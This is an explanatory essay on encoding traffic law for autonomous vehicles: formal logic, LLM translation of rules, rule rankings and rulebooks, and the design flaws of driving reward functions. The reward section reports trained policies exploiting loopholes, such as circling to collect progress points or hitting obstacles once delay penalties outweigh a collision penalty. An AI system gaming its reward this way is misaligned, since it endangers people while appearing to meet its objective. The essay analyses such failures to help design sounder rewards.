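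Maierhofer and colleagues' formalisation of the German rule against unnecessary braking has no term for people. The law forbids a driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. In the formalisation, a car with no vehicle ahead violates the rule if it brakes at more than 2 metres per second squared. A person running across an otherwise empty motorway is clearly a compelling reason to brake hard, but if a developer used the formula as a constraint on a planner, it would discourage the planner from doing so.

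The published definition of unnecessary braking also seems to contain a slip. It connects "the car is braking" to the remaining conditions with "if … then" when it should use "and", so read literally, it counts every car that isn't braking as braking unnecessarily. The program used in the test can't have worked this way, since 95% of vehicles passed.

Rizaldi and colleagues used Isabelle, software that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to prove that their code detects overtaking exactly as they had defined it. Such a proof guards against programming errors but does not establish that the definition is what the legislature meant. In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that how to ensure digital rules keep the original intent is unresolved. They propose two automated checks, equivalence verification and model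 checking. Checks of this kind can reveal contradictions and accidental changes between versions of a rule, but someone who knows the law still has to decide whether the first formal version was right.

### Turning compliance into a number

A yes-or-no answer suits an investigator examining a recording after a crash, one of the uses Rizaldi and colleagues had in mind. A planner that compares hundreds of candidate paths needs more detail, such as how far each path departs from a rule, because every path may break at least one.

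Signal temporal logic provides this through a quantity called robustness, which is positive if a formula is satisfied and negative if it is violated. For a simple comparison, robustness is the margin. If the required distance is 22 metres and the actual distance is 30, the robustness is 8. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

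Suppose the rule is "always keep at least 22 metres from the vehicle ahead", and a car measures that distance once a second and gets 30, 26, 20 and 24 metres. The margins are 8, 4, −2 and 2 metres. The robustness is the smallest margin, −2, which means the car violated the rule and was 2 metres too close at the worst moment.

A planner can reject every path with negative robustness. For rules that may sometimes give way to others, Manas and colleagues describe adding a penalty to the cost function instead, and robustness lets that penalty grow with the size of the violation. As a term in a reward, such a penalty could look like this:

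$$r_t=-w\cdot\max(0,\;d_{\text{safe}}-d_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the actual distance at step $t$ and $w$ is a weight. For the four measurements above, the penalty is $2w$ at the third step and zero at the others. This gives the learning algorithm more guidance than a fixed penalty for any violation, since a policy that reduces a violation from 10 metres to 5 already earns a higher return.

The reward in this formula deliberately differs from robustness in two ways. It adds up violations over time, whereas robustness keeps only the worst moment, so a car that is 2 metres too close for one second gets the same robustness value as one that is 2 metres too close for an hour. Robustness also keeps rising as the car drops further back, so training a policy to maximise it would encourage a gap of 200 metres where 22 are enough. The zero inside the reward's maximum removes that incentive.

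Combining several rules is harder because their margins may be in different units. Taking the smaller of "3 metres" and "1 metre per second" is meaningless until somebody chooses a common scale. Traffic law doesn't provide one, so the designer has to choose weights here too.

### Translation by language models

Formalising traffic rules by hand takes a lot of expert time, and the formulas need revising whenever the law changes. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work with large language models.

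Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, used GPT-4.1 to translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and logical rules. Their prompt takes the model through four stages:

1. Identify who the rule applies to, which action it covers, under what conditions, and whether it permits, forbids or requires the action. Also list any exceptions and unstated assumptions.
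2. Describe the traffic scene that the rule presupposes.
3. Translate the rule and the scene into predicates, preferably from a list of 60 that the researchers provide.
4. Output the program with a short explanation.

One rule forbids drivers from overtaking in the oncoming lane on a road with a solid white line. The rule omits the facts that such a road has at least two lanes and that the line separates opposing traffic. The model adds these facts in the first two stages, and they become conditions in the Prolog program.

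The researchers tested the method on 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. Human experts checked whether each program ran and captured the whole rule, and they accepted 15 of the 20. Two simpler prompts, each with 19 worked examples, produced 12 correct programs from ordinary English and 11 from a simplified, more regular English.

The advantage over ordinary English is small for a test of this size. The two prompts differed on five rules, with the four-stage prompt succeeding on four of them and the simpler one on the fifth. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a third of the time.

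All three methods failed on the same three rules. One forbids drivers from starting to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Another, the only rule in the set about pedestrians, allows a pedestrian crossing a road with a solid white line to trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane.

Even the successful translations often left the difficult terms undefined. For a rule about safe distance, the model typically wrote a predicate called "safe_distance" without defining it in metres. Prolog also has no built-in operators for time, and the model tended to translate "Stop until the light turns green" as a permanent ban on continuing.

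*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger-scale system with a different goal. Given a traffic scene, the system finds the provisions of Chinese law that apply and lists, in words rather than formulas, what the car must and must not do.

The researchers divided four national laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, and classified traffic scenes using 227 tags, such as "T-intersection". For each tag, they trained a short string of numbers that is given to a language model with the text of a provision to help it decide whether the tag applies. The model itself, the small open Qwen3-8B, was not changed. For each scene the car meets, the system retrieves every provision whose tags are all present, and the model extracts the duties and prohibitions. If the scene description lacks a tag, the system leaves out the provisions that depend on it.

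To test the second step, they reduced 5,897 recorded scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of tags. The table compares their method with the best alternative in each test, which always let the model look up relevant text before answering. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Task | Best alternative | Jian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matching provisions to scene tags | 0.513 | 0.804 |
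| Listing what the car must do | 0.364 | 0.733 |
| Listing what the car must not do | 0.390 | 0.772 |

The paper reports these gains as 29.1%, 36.9% and 38.2%. These are percentage-point differences, so the relative improvements are larger, about 57% for matching and roughly 100% for the two lists.

The scores for the lists are harder to interpret. The researchers derived the correct requirements by hand, and a program counted how many words the model's answer shared with theirs. "Overtake only on the left" and "overtake only on the right" contradict each other but share four of their five words, so they would score 0.8, higher than the method's average on either list. A stricter measure, which compares pairs of neighbouring words, gives the method 0.592 for duties and 0.675 for prohibitions, but it would also rate those two sentences as similar. Having lawyers judge whether each requirement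 was correct, as in the Prolog study, would be more informative.

Without extra help, the language model assigned far too many tags to the provisions. It found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were correct. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk", because these usually occur with traffic lights. The same model did well on questions from the Chinese driving-licence exam, so a model can answer questions about traffic law correctly and still misidentify where the law applies.

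Jian and colleagues also used their monitor on 20 self-driving systems in a national competition, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving. According to the paper, experts confirmed the monitor's results.

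The best language models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B, and would probably make fewer translation mistakes. But a better model still can't look up how many metres count as "sufficient" if no legislature or court has decided.

### How much of a traffic code exists in logic?

None of these projects reports what share of a traffic code it covers. They do show how many rules each of them encoded.

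| Project | What it encoded |
|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues | One German paragraph on overtaking, as three formulas |
| Esterle and colleagues | Six German rules for dual carriageways |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, motorways | Nine German rules |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, junctions | Five German rules |
| Zin and colleagues | 15 correct translations of 20 German rules about one road marking |
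| Jian and colleagues | 310 Chinese provisions, sorted by the scenes they apply to but not written as formulas |

The rules in the two papers by Maierhofer's group draw on parts of 13 of the more than 50 sections in Germany's road traffic regulations. This is a rough measure of coverage. It understates how much of the law relevant to a car has been formalised, because the group has published further rules online and some sections concern authorities rather than drivers. However, most of the 13 sections contain paragraphs that the papers do not use.

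Manas and colleagues say that encoding an entire traffic code is arduous and that researchers usually start with a subset, such as motorway driving. Motorways are a sensible choice because they have few types of road user and no crossings. In 2021 the US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for self-driving cars, which could spare each company from doing the same work.

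Rules about pedestrians are among the largest gaps in the German work. Esterle and colleagues excluded them, as did the junction paper. Codifying them would not be difficult. The duty in section 26 to let people cross who recognisably want to use a pedestrian crossing could look like this:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{approaching crossing}\wedge\text{wants to cross}\Rightarrow\text{gives way}\big)$$

Concretising "wants to cross" is much harder, because it requires a model that predicts what pedestrians will do.

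## What should the car do when rules conflict with each other or with safety?

A formula for a safe distance or a stop line describes a single rule, but a car may be unable to obey every rule at once. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) gives the everyday example of a truck that stops to unload and blocks a lane beside a solid centre line. A car that never crossed the line would be stuck behind the truck, though nobody would blame a driver who waited a reasonable time and then crossed safely.

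### A van, a solid line and a pedestrian

Suppose a delivery van and a pedestrian unloading it take up 2.6 metres of a 3.5-metre lane. The car behind is 2 metres wide, so it can't pass without crossing a solid line. Nothing is coming the other way, and the van will leave in two minutes. The car's designers want it to stay at least 1.5 metres from pedestrians.

| Option | Gap to the pedestrian | Shortfall from 1.5 m | Distance over the line | Delay |
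|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | More than 1.5 m | 0 | 0 | 120 s |
| Pass close | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.6 m | 5 s |
| Pass wide | 1.5 m | 0 | 2.6 m | 5 s |

Waiting obeys both the line rule and the clearance rule but delays the car, and a very long wait could also break the rule against blocking traffic. Passing wide breaks the line rule, while passing close breaks it by less but also breaks the clearance rule.

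### Adding up the penalties

The usual method is a weighted sum. With invented weights, the cost of an option could be

$$C=20\,p+10\,\ell+0.2\,t$$

where $p$ is the shortfall in metres, $\ell$ is the distance over the line in metres, and $t$ is the delay in seconds. Waiting costs 24, passing wide costs 27, and passing close costs 37, so the car waits.

A small change reverses this. If the weight on delay rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the penalty for waiting is 30 and the penalty for passing wide is still about 27, so the car crosses the line. Lowering the weight on the line from 10 to 8 has the same effect. A slower delivery also makes the car cross, because with the original weights it passes whenever the expected wait exceeds 135 seconds.

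A human driver might also cross after a couple of minutes, so this last reversal is reasonable. But the same arithmetic applies to the pedestrian. If roadworks on the far side leave no room to pass wide, passing close still has a penalty of 37, so the car drives past the pedestrian at a distance of half a metre whenever the expected wait exceeds 185 seconds. These weights treat the loss of a metre of the pedestrian's safety margin as equal to a 100-second delay for the passengers.

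In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) describe a worse outcome for a policy trained on a weighted reward. If a stationary obstacle blocks the way, the policy may hit it instead of waiting, because the penalty for lack of progress builds up until it exceeds the penalty for a collision. They argue that adjusting the weights may reduce this problem but won't eliminate it.

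The choice also depends on how far ahead the car plans. A planner that considers only the next 3 seconds counts at most 3 seconds of delay, a penalty of 0.6, so it would choose to wait every time it replanned, however long the van stayed. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a related example, in which a car approaches a sign restricting overtaking while it is passing a long truck. A planner with a short horizon detects no problem until the car is near the sign, when it may be too late to finish overtaking or drop back.

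### Ranking the rules strictly

If the rules are strictly ranked, nobody has to decide how much the pedestrian's safety is worth relative to other goals. The program compares options on the highest rule and uses a lower rule only to break a tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

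If the car ranks pedestrian clearance first, the solid line second and delay third, it rules out passing close, which leaves the pedestrian less room than waiting or passing wide. Those two options are equal on clearance, but passing wide crosses the line. The car therefore waits, even if the van has broken down and will be there until tomorrow.

The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) changed lanes when it approached a stationary vehicle too fast to stop. When it was going slowly enough, it stopped behind the vehicle. Its hierarchy ranked lane markings above the rule to keep moving, so no wait could be long enough to justify a lane change.

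Ranking delay above the solid-line rule doesn't help much. The car would then pass the van wide, even if the van were going to leave in 6 seconds. It would drive 2.6 metres over a solid line to save one second. Under a strict ranking, a negligible gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one, so neither order produces "wait a reasonable time, then pass".

The same fault can appear in the highest-ranked rule. Suppose that rule is to minimise the estimated probability of hitting somebody. Two paths almost never have exactly the same probability, so a difference of one in a billion would settle the choice, and the lower rules would hardly ever matter. A threshold such as 1.5 metres of clearance prevents this by treating every path that meets it as equally good.

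Another remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but that can make the ranking circular. Suppose clearance shortfalls within 10 centimetres of each other count as equal, and three paths have shortfalls of 0, 8 and 16 centimetres and cross the line by 3, 2 and 1 metres. The 8-centimetre path beats the 0-centimetre path because it crosses the line by less, and the 16-centimetre path beats the 8-centimetre path for the same reason. But the 0-centimetre path beats the 16-centimetre path on clearance, so there is no best path.

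### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a scheme that lets designers leave some pairs of rules unranked. They used it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and grows with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, the number could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. For a collision with a person, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision still brakes.

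A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial order, which ranks some pairs of rules but not others. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, $x$ violates some higher-ranked rule less than $y$ does.

Suppose that, in the van example, pedestrian clearance ranks above both staying behind the line and avoiding delay, and those two are unranked relative to each other. Passing wide is then better than passing close, because the pedestrian's extra metre of clearance matters more than the car's extra metre over the line. Waiting is also better than passing close. But compared with passing wide, waiting does better on the line and worse on delay. Since neither of those rules outranks the other, the rulebook doesn't determine which option to choose.

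Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a regulator could fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to developers. The car still has to choose an action, so developers refine the rulebook until it orders every pair of options. They can rank two unranked rules, add a new rule at the bottom, or merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses a preference in the original rulebook.

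Merging works well for the van. If line-crossing and delay have equal rank and keep their earlier weights, the car passes wide whenever it expects to wait more than 135 seconds. It never passes close to save time, because clearance is not part of the weighted sum. If roadworks rule out passing wide, the car waits. The weights on line-crossing and delay are still arbitrary, but an error in them can no longer reduce the pedestrian's clearance.

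The order of the rules changed the paths that the nuTonomy researchers planned around a stationary vehicle. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the path stayed in the lane but went closer to the vehicle than the clearance rule allowed. When clearance ranked higher, the path crossed the lane boundary.

### Finding the path with the least violation

A planner that treats every rule as a hard limit finds no solution when every path breaks at least one. Minimum-violation planning instead ranks the rules by priority and looks for the path that violates them least. In a typical version, the planner builds a graph of short movements and records how much each movement violates each rule. It then totals each rule's violations along each path and compares the paths on these totals, starting with the highest-priority rule.

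This idea can also be used to judge a drive afterwards. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a method in which a path fails if the car could have taken another that violated only lower-priority rules. Passing the pedestrian closely would fail this test if the car could have passed wide. Crossing the line would not fail if every alternative broke a more important rule.

A planner that adjusts its path continuously can follow a strict ranking by solving several optimisation problems in a row. It first minimises violations of the highest-ranked rules, then works down the levels without increasing violations at any higher level, and finally optimises performance. With three levels of rules, it solves four problems each time the car replans, perhaps 10 to 100 times a second. Developers often save time by solving a single problem instead, minimising a weighted sum in which higher rules have much larger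 weights.

If each rule is either kept or broken, suitable weights can reproduce a strict ranking of the rules exactly. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, gives each rule the weight $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it. For three ranked rules, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. The lower two add up to 3, so breaking both still counts for less than breaking the top rule.

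This no longer works if penalties grow with the size of the violation, because no fixed weight is then large enough for every wait. To keep the car behind the van during a 120-second wait, the weight on crossing the line must be at least 8.9 per metre in the earlier formula. For a one-hour wait it must be about 437, because passing close to the van crosses less of the line and becomes the lower-penalty way past.

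The shape of the penalty matters as well. Suppose the car gains $g$ in efficiency for each metre $s$ by which it cuts into the pedestrian's clearance. With a penalty proportional to $s$, its total cost is $ws-gs$, which is smallest at $s=0$ whenever the weight $w$ exceeds $g$. With a squared penalty, the cost is $ws^2-gs$, which is smallest at

$$s=\frac{g}{2w}$$

If $g$ is 2 and $w$ is 20, the car goes 5 centimetres too close. Raising $w$ to 200 reduces that to 5 millimetres, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

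Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, prove general versions of these results and calculate which weights would reproduce a strict ranking in simulated driving with 25 rules. Nearly equal weights for safety, law and comfort worked in nine of the eleven types of scene they calibrated, whereas the common practice was to set them at 100, 10 and 1. Some scenes needed a comfort weight of at least 89. But no set of weights stayed valid throughout a drive, and a valid set typically lasted only one measurement.

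Their proof applies to convex problems, in which any blend of two possible paths is also possible. It can therefore help a planner choose how much room to leave, but it doesn't directly cover the choice between waiting and passing, because a path halfway between those two might run into the back of the van.

### Results from planners and trained policies

The same group, from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, had earlier built a planner with squared penalties. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort the planner's rules into four levels (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), with weights that span eight orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that a large enough benefit on a lower level can still outweigh a violation on a higher one.

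In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was 0.04 percentage points below that of a replay of the human driver's path. It did worse on some individual rules, including by 2.3 points on speed limits and 2.1 on staying within the drivable area. The planner had no dedicated term for 12 of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks. It often scored well on these, partly because few scenes tested them.

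With a 90-millisecond limit on processor time, the planner took a median of 28 milliseconds and at most 104. This is about fast enough to replan ten times a second on a workstation, though the researchers don't claim it would always meet that deadline in a car.

Reinforcement learning usually requires turning the hierarchy back into a single number. Abouelazm and colleagues give each level of their reward a fixed fraction of the weight of the level above. They rank progress higher than most rulebooks do, because a policy rewarded too little for progress may learn never to move. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, their policies had 21% fewer collisions on average than policies trained with other rewards. The new reward also included a measure of risk before a collision, so the hierarchy may explain only part of the improvement. The reward had no term for yielding to pedestrians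 at crosswalks.

### Writing the exception into the rule

Some conflicts disappear if the formal rule includes its legal exceptions. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, distinguish an exception, where a rule doesn't apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where a driver breaks a rule that does apply. Their main example is a car waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it. With the names simplified, their formula is

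$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{red light at junction}\Rightarrow(\text{stopped before line})\vee(\text{priority vehicle behind}\wedge\text{crosses line})\big)$$

The part after "or" ($\vee$) allows the car to cross the line to let the ambulance through but doesn't require it to, since a car that stays put still satisfies the first part. Yet Manas and Paschke describe staying put as a violation in their test. To make it one, they would need a separate formula for the duty to give way.

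They used their formulas to check recorded and hand-edited drives, so they didn't need to rank the rules. They tested two kinds of exception, with one compliant and one non-compliant drive for each. Checking a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, which they say may be too slow for use while driving.

An exception for the van could look like this:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{crosses solid line}\Rightarrow\text{lane blocked}\wedge\text{has waited }t_w\wedge\text{oncoming lane clear}\big)$$

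With this formula and pedestrian clearance at the top of a strict ranking, the car waits for $t_w$ and then passes wide, as a sensible human driver would. Someone still has to foresee the situation and choose $t_w$. The car also has to distinguish a parked van from the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, or it may drive past the queue on the wrong side of the road.

*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) trains policies on this kind of situation, citing an exception in German law for a blocked lane. The policies train first without such exceptions, then on scenes that require them. The simulator's true state determines when the exception applies, so this setup doesn't test whether the car could recognise a blocked lane for itself. Manas and Paschke also assume the system detects exceptions correctly.

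### Do people agree with the ranking?

Chang and colleagues compared a ranking of driving rules with human judgement. They formalised 19 rules and sorted them into groups, such as avoiding collisions, keeping to the road layout, and driving predictably. They used a dataset of 92 traffic scenes for which people had said which of two paths they preferred.

Their ranking agreed with the majority preference for 80.9% of the pairs. This is close to the best one could expect, because a typical annotator agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time. The researchers also tried every order of the groups below collision avoidance, separately for each scene. Choosing the best order for each scene raised agreement to only 86%, even though the researchers chose and scored the orders using the same judgements.

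In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car. Under the standard ranking, the better choice was an evasive manoeuvre that gave them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judged the car less harshly because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. A rule that measures only distance can't account for who caused the lack of space.

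The comparison doesn't settle the van example, because the researchers couldn't include progress with that dataset. It can help test whether people prefer more clearance to staying in lane, but not how long they think a car should wait before crossing a solid line.

The benchmark can also search for failures in driving software. Chang and colleagues tested a simple rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In ordinary scenes with pedestrians or cyclists, the planner broke at least one rule in 86% of runs and the trained policy in 98%. These figures are not rates of dangerous driving, because the search deliberately looked for violations and some rules concern minor matters such as keeping to the centre of the lane.

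### Who should set the ranking?

Engineers set most of these priorities today, sometimes without meaning to. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. If that behaviour came from training data, perhaps nobody at the company chose that priority.

Censi and colleagues, who were engineers at a self-driving car company, argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. One of their experiments is a good argument for this. They simulated a car that suddenly encountered two oncoming vehicles, one in each lane, and could not avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down.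 When collisions that would be the car's fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. A company that may have to pay for its car's mistakes has an obvious interest in the second ranking.

Legislators have the authority to make such choices, but they can't rank every pair of rules. The 19 rules in *ScenicRules* allow more than $10^{35}$ possible orders. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software and estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. A legislature could plausibly debate the order of a dozen groups. It could also write specific exceptions, such as one that sets how long a driver must wait behind a blocked lane.

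Surveys of public preferences can inform these decisions but are a poor way to make them. People who watch a simulated drive may approve of an illegal manoeuvre, but their approval doesn't give a company the right to perform it. The people most at risk, such as pedestrians, may also be a minority of those asked. In 2023, Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far self-driving cars should follow prioritised rules.

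Local custom complicates any national ranking of the rules. In the "Massachusetts left", for example, a driver turns left just as the light goes green, before the oncoming traffic moves. Local drivers may expect this and leave room for it, even though the oncoming cars have priority. Censi and colleagues suggest that a car could adapt to local driving by learning some quantities from data, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle. They argue that this can't compromise safety as long as the safety rules stay at the top of the ranking.

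The car's choice depends on which quantities it learns, as well as on how its rules are ranked. Suppose local drivers routinely pass pedestrians at half a metre, and the car learns 0.5 metres as its required clearance instead of 1.5. Passing half a metre from the person unloading the van then satisfies the clearance rule, and the car crosses the line by a metre less than it would if it left 1.5 metres. So if the car passes, it passes close, even though nobody has changed the ranking. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the minimum distance from pedestrians and letting cars learn only less critical habits, such as how quickly to pull away from a traffic light.

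## How do reward functions for driving go wrong?

Designers have to turn even a well-ranked set of rules into a number before a policy can train on it, and they often choose that number badly. In a paper released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for finding such mistakes and applied them to 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the rewards in detail, mostly by corresponding with the researchers who designed them.

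| Check | Question for the designer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | Yes in 13 of 19 publications |
| 2. Preference order | Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Accepted risk | How often could a car crash and still match a parked one? | In all 9, more often than a drunk teenage driver does |
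| 4. Loopholes | Does a trained car behave badly in a way that the reward pays for? | One case, in a racing game |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something that matters? | No count |
| 6. Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the trained car looked right? | Yes in all 8 cases where they explained their process |
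| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper describe the whole task? | Only 1 of 10 did so thoroughly |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks definitely has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning that it might. For example, designing a reward by trial and error can produce one that works only with the algorithm, training time and roads the designers used.

### Hints about how to drive

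Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps. It is tempting in driving because the main result, a safe arrival, comes only at the end of a trip, and an untrained car almost never gets that far. Knox and colleagues found rewards for overtaking and for keeping away from other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes, leaving the middle of the lane, and steering in any direction but straight ahead. Each of these is reasonable most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies to a car that moves over to give more room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

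The loophole in the table came from such a hint. A team training a car for a racing game noticed that it took poor lines around the track, partly because the reward encouraged it to stay in the centre. A worse loophole arises if a car earns points for progress and loses none for going back, because it can then drive in circles and collect the same points for ever. Knox and colleagues found no loopholes that blatant in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already fixed them by trial and error.

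There is a way to give hints without this danger, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The designer gives every state a value $\Phi$, such as minus the distance left to the destination, and pays the car the change in that value at each step. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the payments over a drive add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_1)$$

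The terms in between cancel, so a car that drives in a circle earns nothing from the hint. If $\Phi$ is also zero wherever a drive can end, the hint's total depends only on the starting point, and the hint can't change which policy is best. Eight of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail contained hints, and none of those eight papers gave such a guarantee.

### A crash or a parked car

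For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. The table gives the estimated returns under three of the rewards, including the one published with CARLA, an open driving simulator that many researchers use.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
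|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving around a roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Turning at a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Only the junction reward has the order right. In the CARLA reward, a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 0.00002 points for wrecking itself completely, which is what it earns by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The crash also ends the drive, so the car misses the points for the second half but keeps those for the first. The roundabout reward deducts 10 points for a collision. A car at the speed that earns the most points gets almost 5 every tenth of a second, so the penalty cancels the points from about a fifth of a second of driving.

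These estimates count every point equally, no matter when the car earns it. But in training, most of the teams discounted later rewards, typically by 1% per step. At ten steps a second, points 30 seconds away count for only 5% of their full value, so losing the rest of a drive deters a crash even less than the table suggests. One of the seven rewards that failed was for the racing game, where nobody expects real-world safety.

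### How much crash risk does a reward accept?

The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Suppose a completed 10-mile trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0, and a trip that ends in a crash scores −500. If the car crashes on a fraction $p$ of its trips, its average return is

$$100(1-p)-500p=100-600p$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is below one sixth. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one trip in six, or about once every 60 miles, scores as well as one that never moves.

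To set the break-even point at a chosen crash rate $p^*$, the penalty has to be

$$C=\frac{100(1-p^*)}{p^*}$$

One crash per 500,000 miles is one in 50,000 trips, which needs a penalty of 4,999,900, or about 5 million.

The published rewards were much closer to 500 than to 5 million. Under the junction reward, a car breaks even if it crashes in 16.5% of attempts, almost exactly the one in six in the example. The turn is about 20 metres long, so that is one crash every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards came from a 2019 system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty grew with the square of the speed, as in the formula from the review by Abouelazm and colleagues, but it still broke even at one crash per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.

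These break-even rates do not predict how a trained car will drive, because training can keep reducing crashes well below them. With a penalty of 500, each crash avoided raises the car's return by 600, even when it already crashes on fewer than one trip in six. The low penalty matters when driving more safely means giving up some other reward. If hurrying earns the car one extra point per trip, it raises the car's return as long as it causes fewer than one additional crash in 600 trips.

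### Training with a penalty of 5 million

A car that has just begun to learn might crash on half its trips. With a penalty of 5 million per crash, it averages about −2.5 million per trip, so the quickest way to improve its score is to stay parked, which teaches it nothing about driving. Even at one crash in 1,000 trips, it averages about −4,900, which is still worse than parking. Driving scores better than parking only once the car is already as safe as the designer wants.

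A large penalty also makes progress hard to measure. For a car that crashes once in 50,000 trips, the return of a single trip has a standard deviation of about

$$5{,}000{,}000\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{50{,}000}}\approx 22{,}000$$

Measuring the agent's average return to within about 10 points would take about 5 million trips, or 50 million miles. A red-light penalty of 5 points would be too small to detect at that precision. Dividing every term by 5 million makes the numbers smaller but leaves their ratios, and therefore the problem, unchanged.

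Knox and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Developers can start from a policy that already drives well, as NVIDIA does by training on human drives first. Or they can start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. *CORAL* (2026), a training scheme for city driving with lidar, similarly leaves out the red-light penalty in the first stage of training and phases it in from the second. Increasing the penalty gradually makes it learnable but doesn't determine how large it should be, and the researchers still chose its full size, a constant, by hand.

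Knox and colleagues also propose expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a trip is worth $20 to its passenger, and deaths are the only cost in the reward. Driving then breaks even at one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million miles if each trip is 10 miles long. This death rate is many times the actual rate on American roads, so a standard valuation can still set a very lax threshold. With every term in money, the designer would at least know how much a minute of delay should weigh against a given risk.

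Newer reward functions don't necessarily distinguish better between offences. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) assigns the same penalty, 1.0, to a collision and to running a red light. A car therefore gains nothing by stopping at a red light if stopping is certain to get it hit from behind, which is sensible. But the penalty for running a red light at an empty junction is also the same as for hitting a car.

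### What traffic-rule terms leave out

A reward term for obeying the law is harder to weight than one for collisions. Knox and colleagues considered using the penalties a driver would face, but these include fines, time lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, with no obvious way to convert between them. The penalties also leave out the harm an offence does to other people.

In practice, the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found, the reward terms in most publications covered only basic rules. It lists rewards or penalties for staying in the lane, keeping to the speed limit, leaving enough distance to the vehicle ahead, respecting right of way, and turning from the correct lane. The list omits traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrian crossings, although at least one of the rewards that Knox and colleagues studied penalised running a red light, at 10 points compared with 50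 for a collision.

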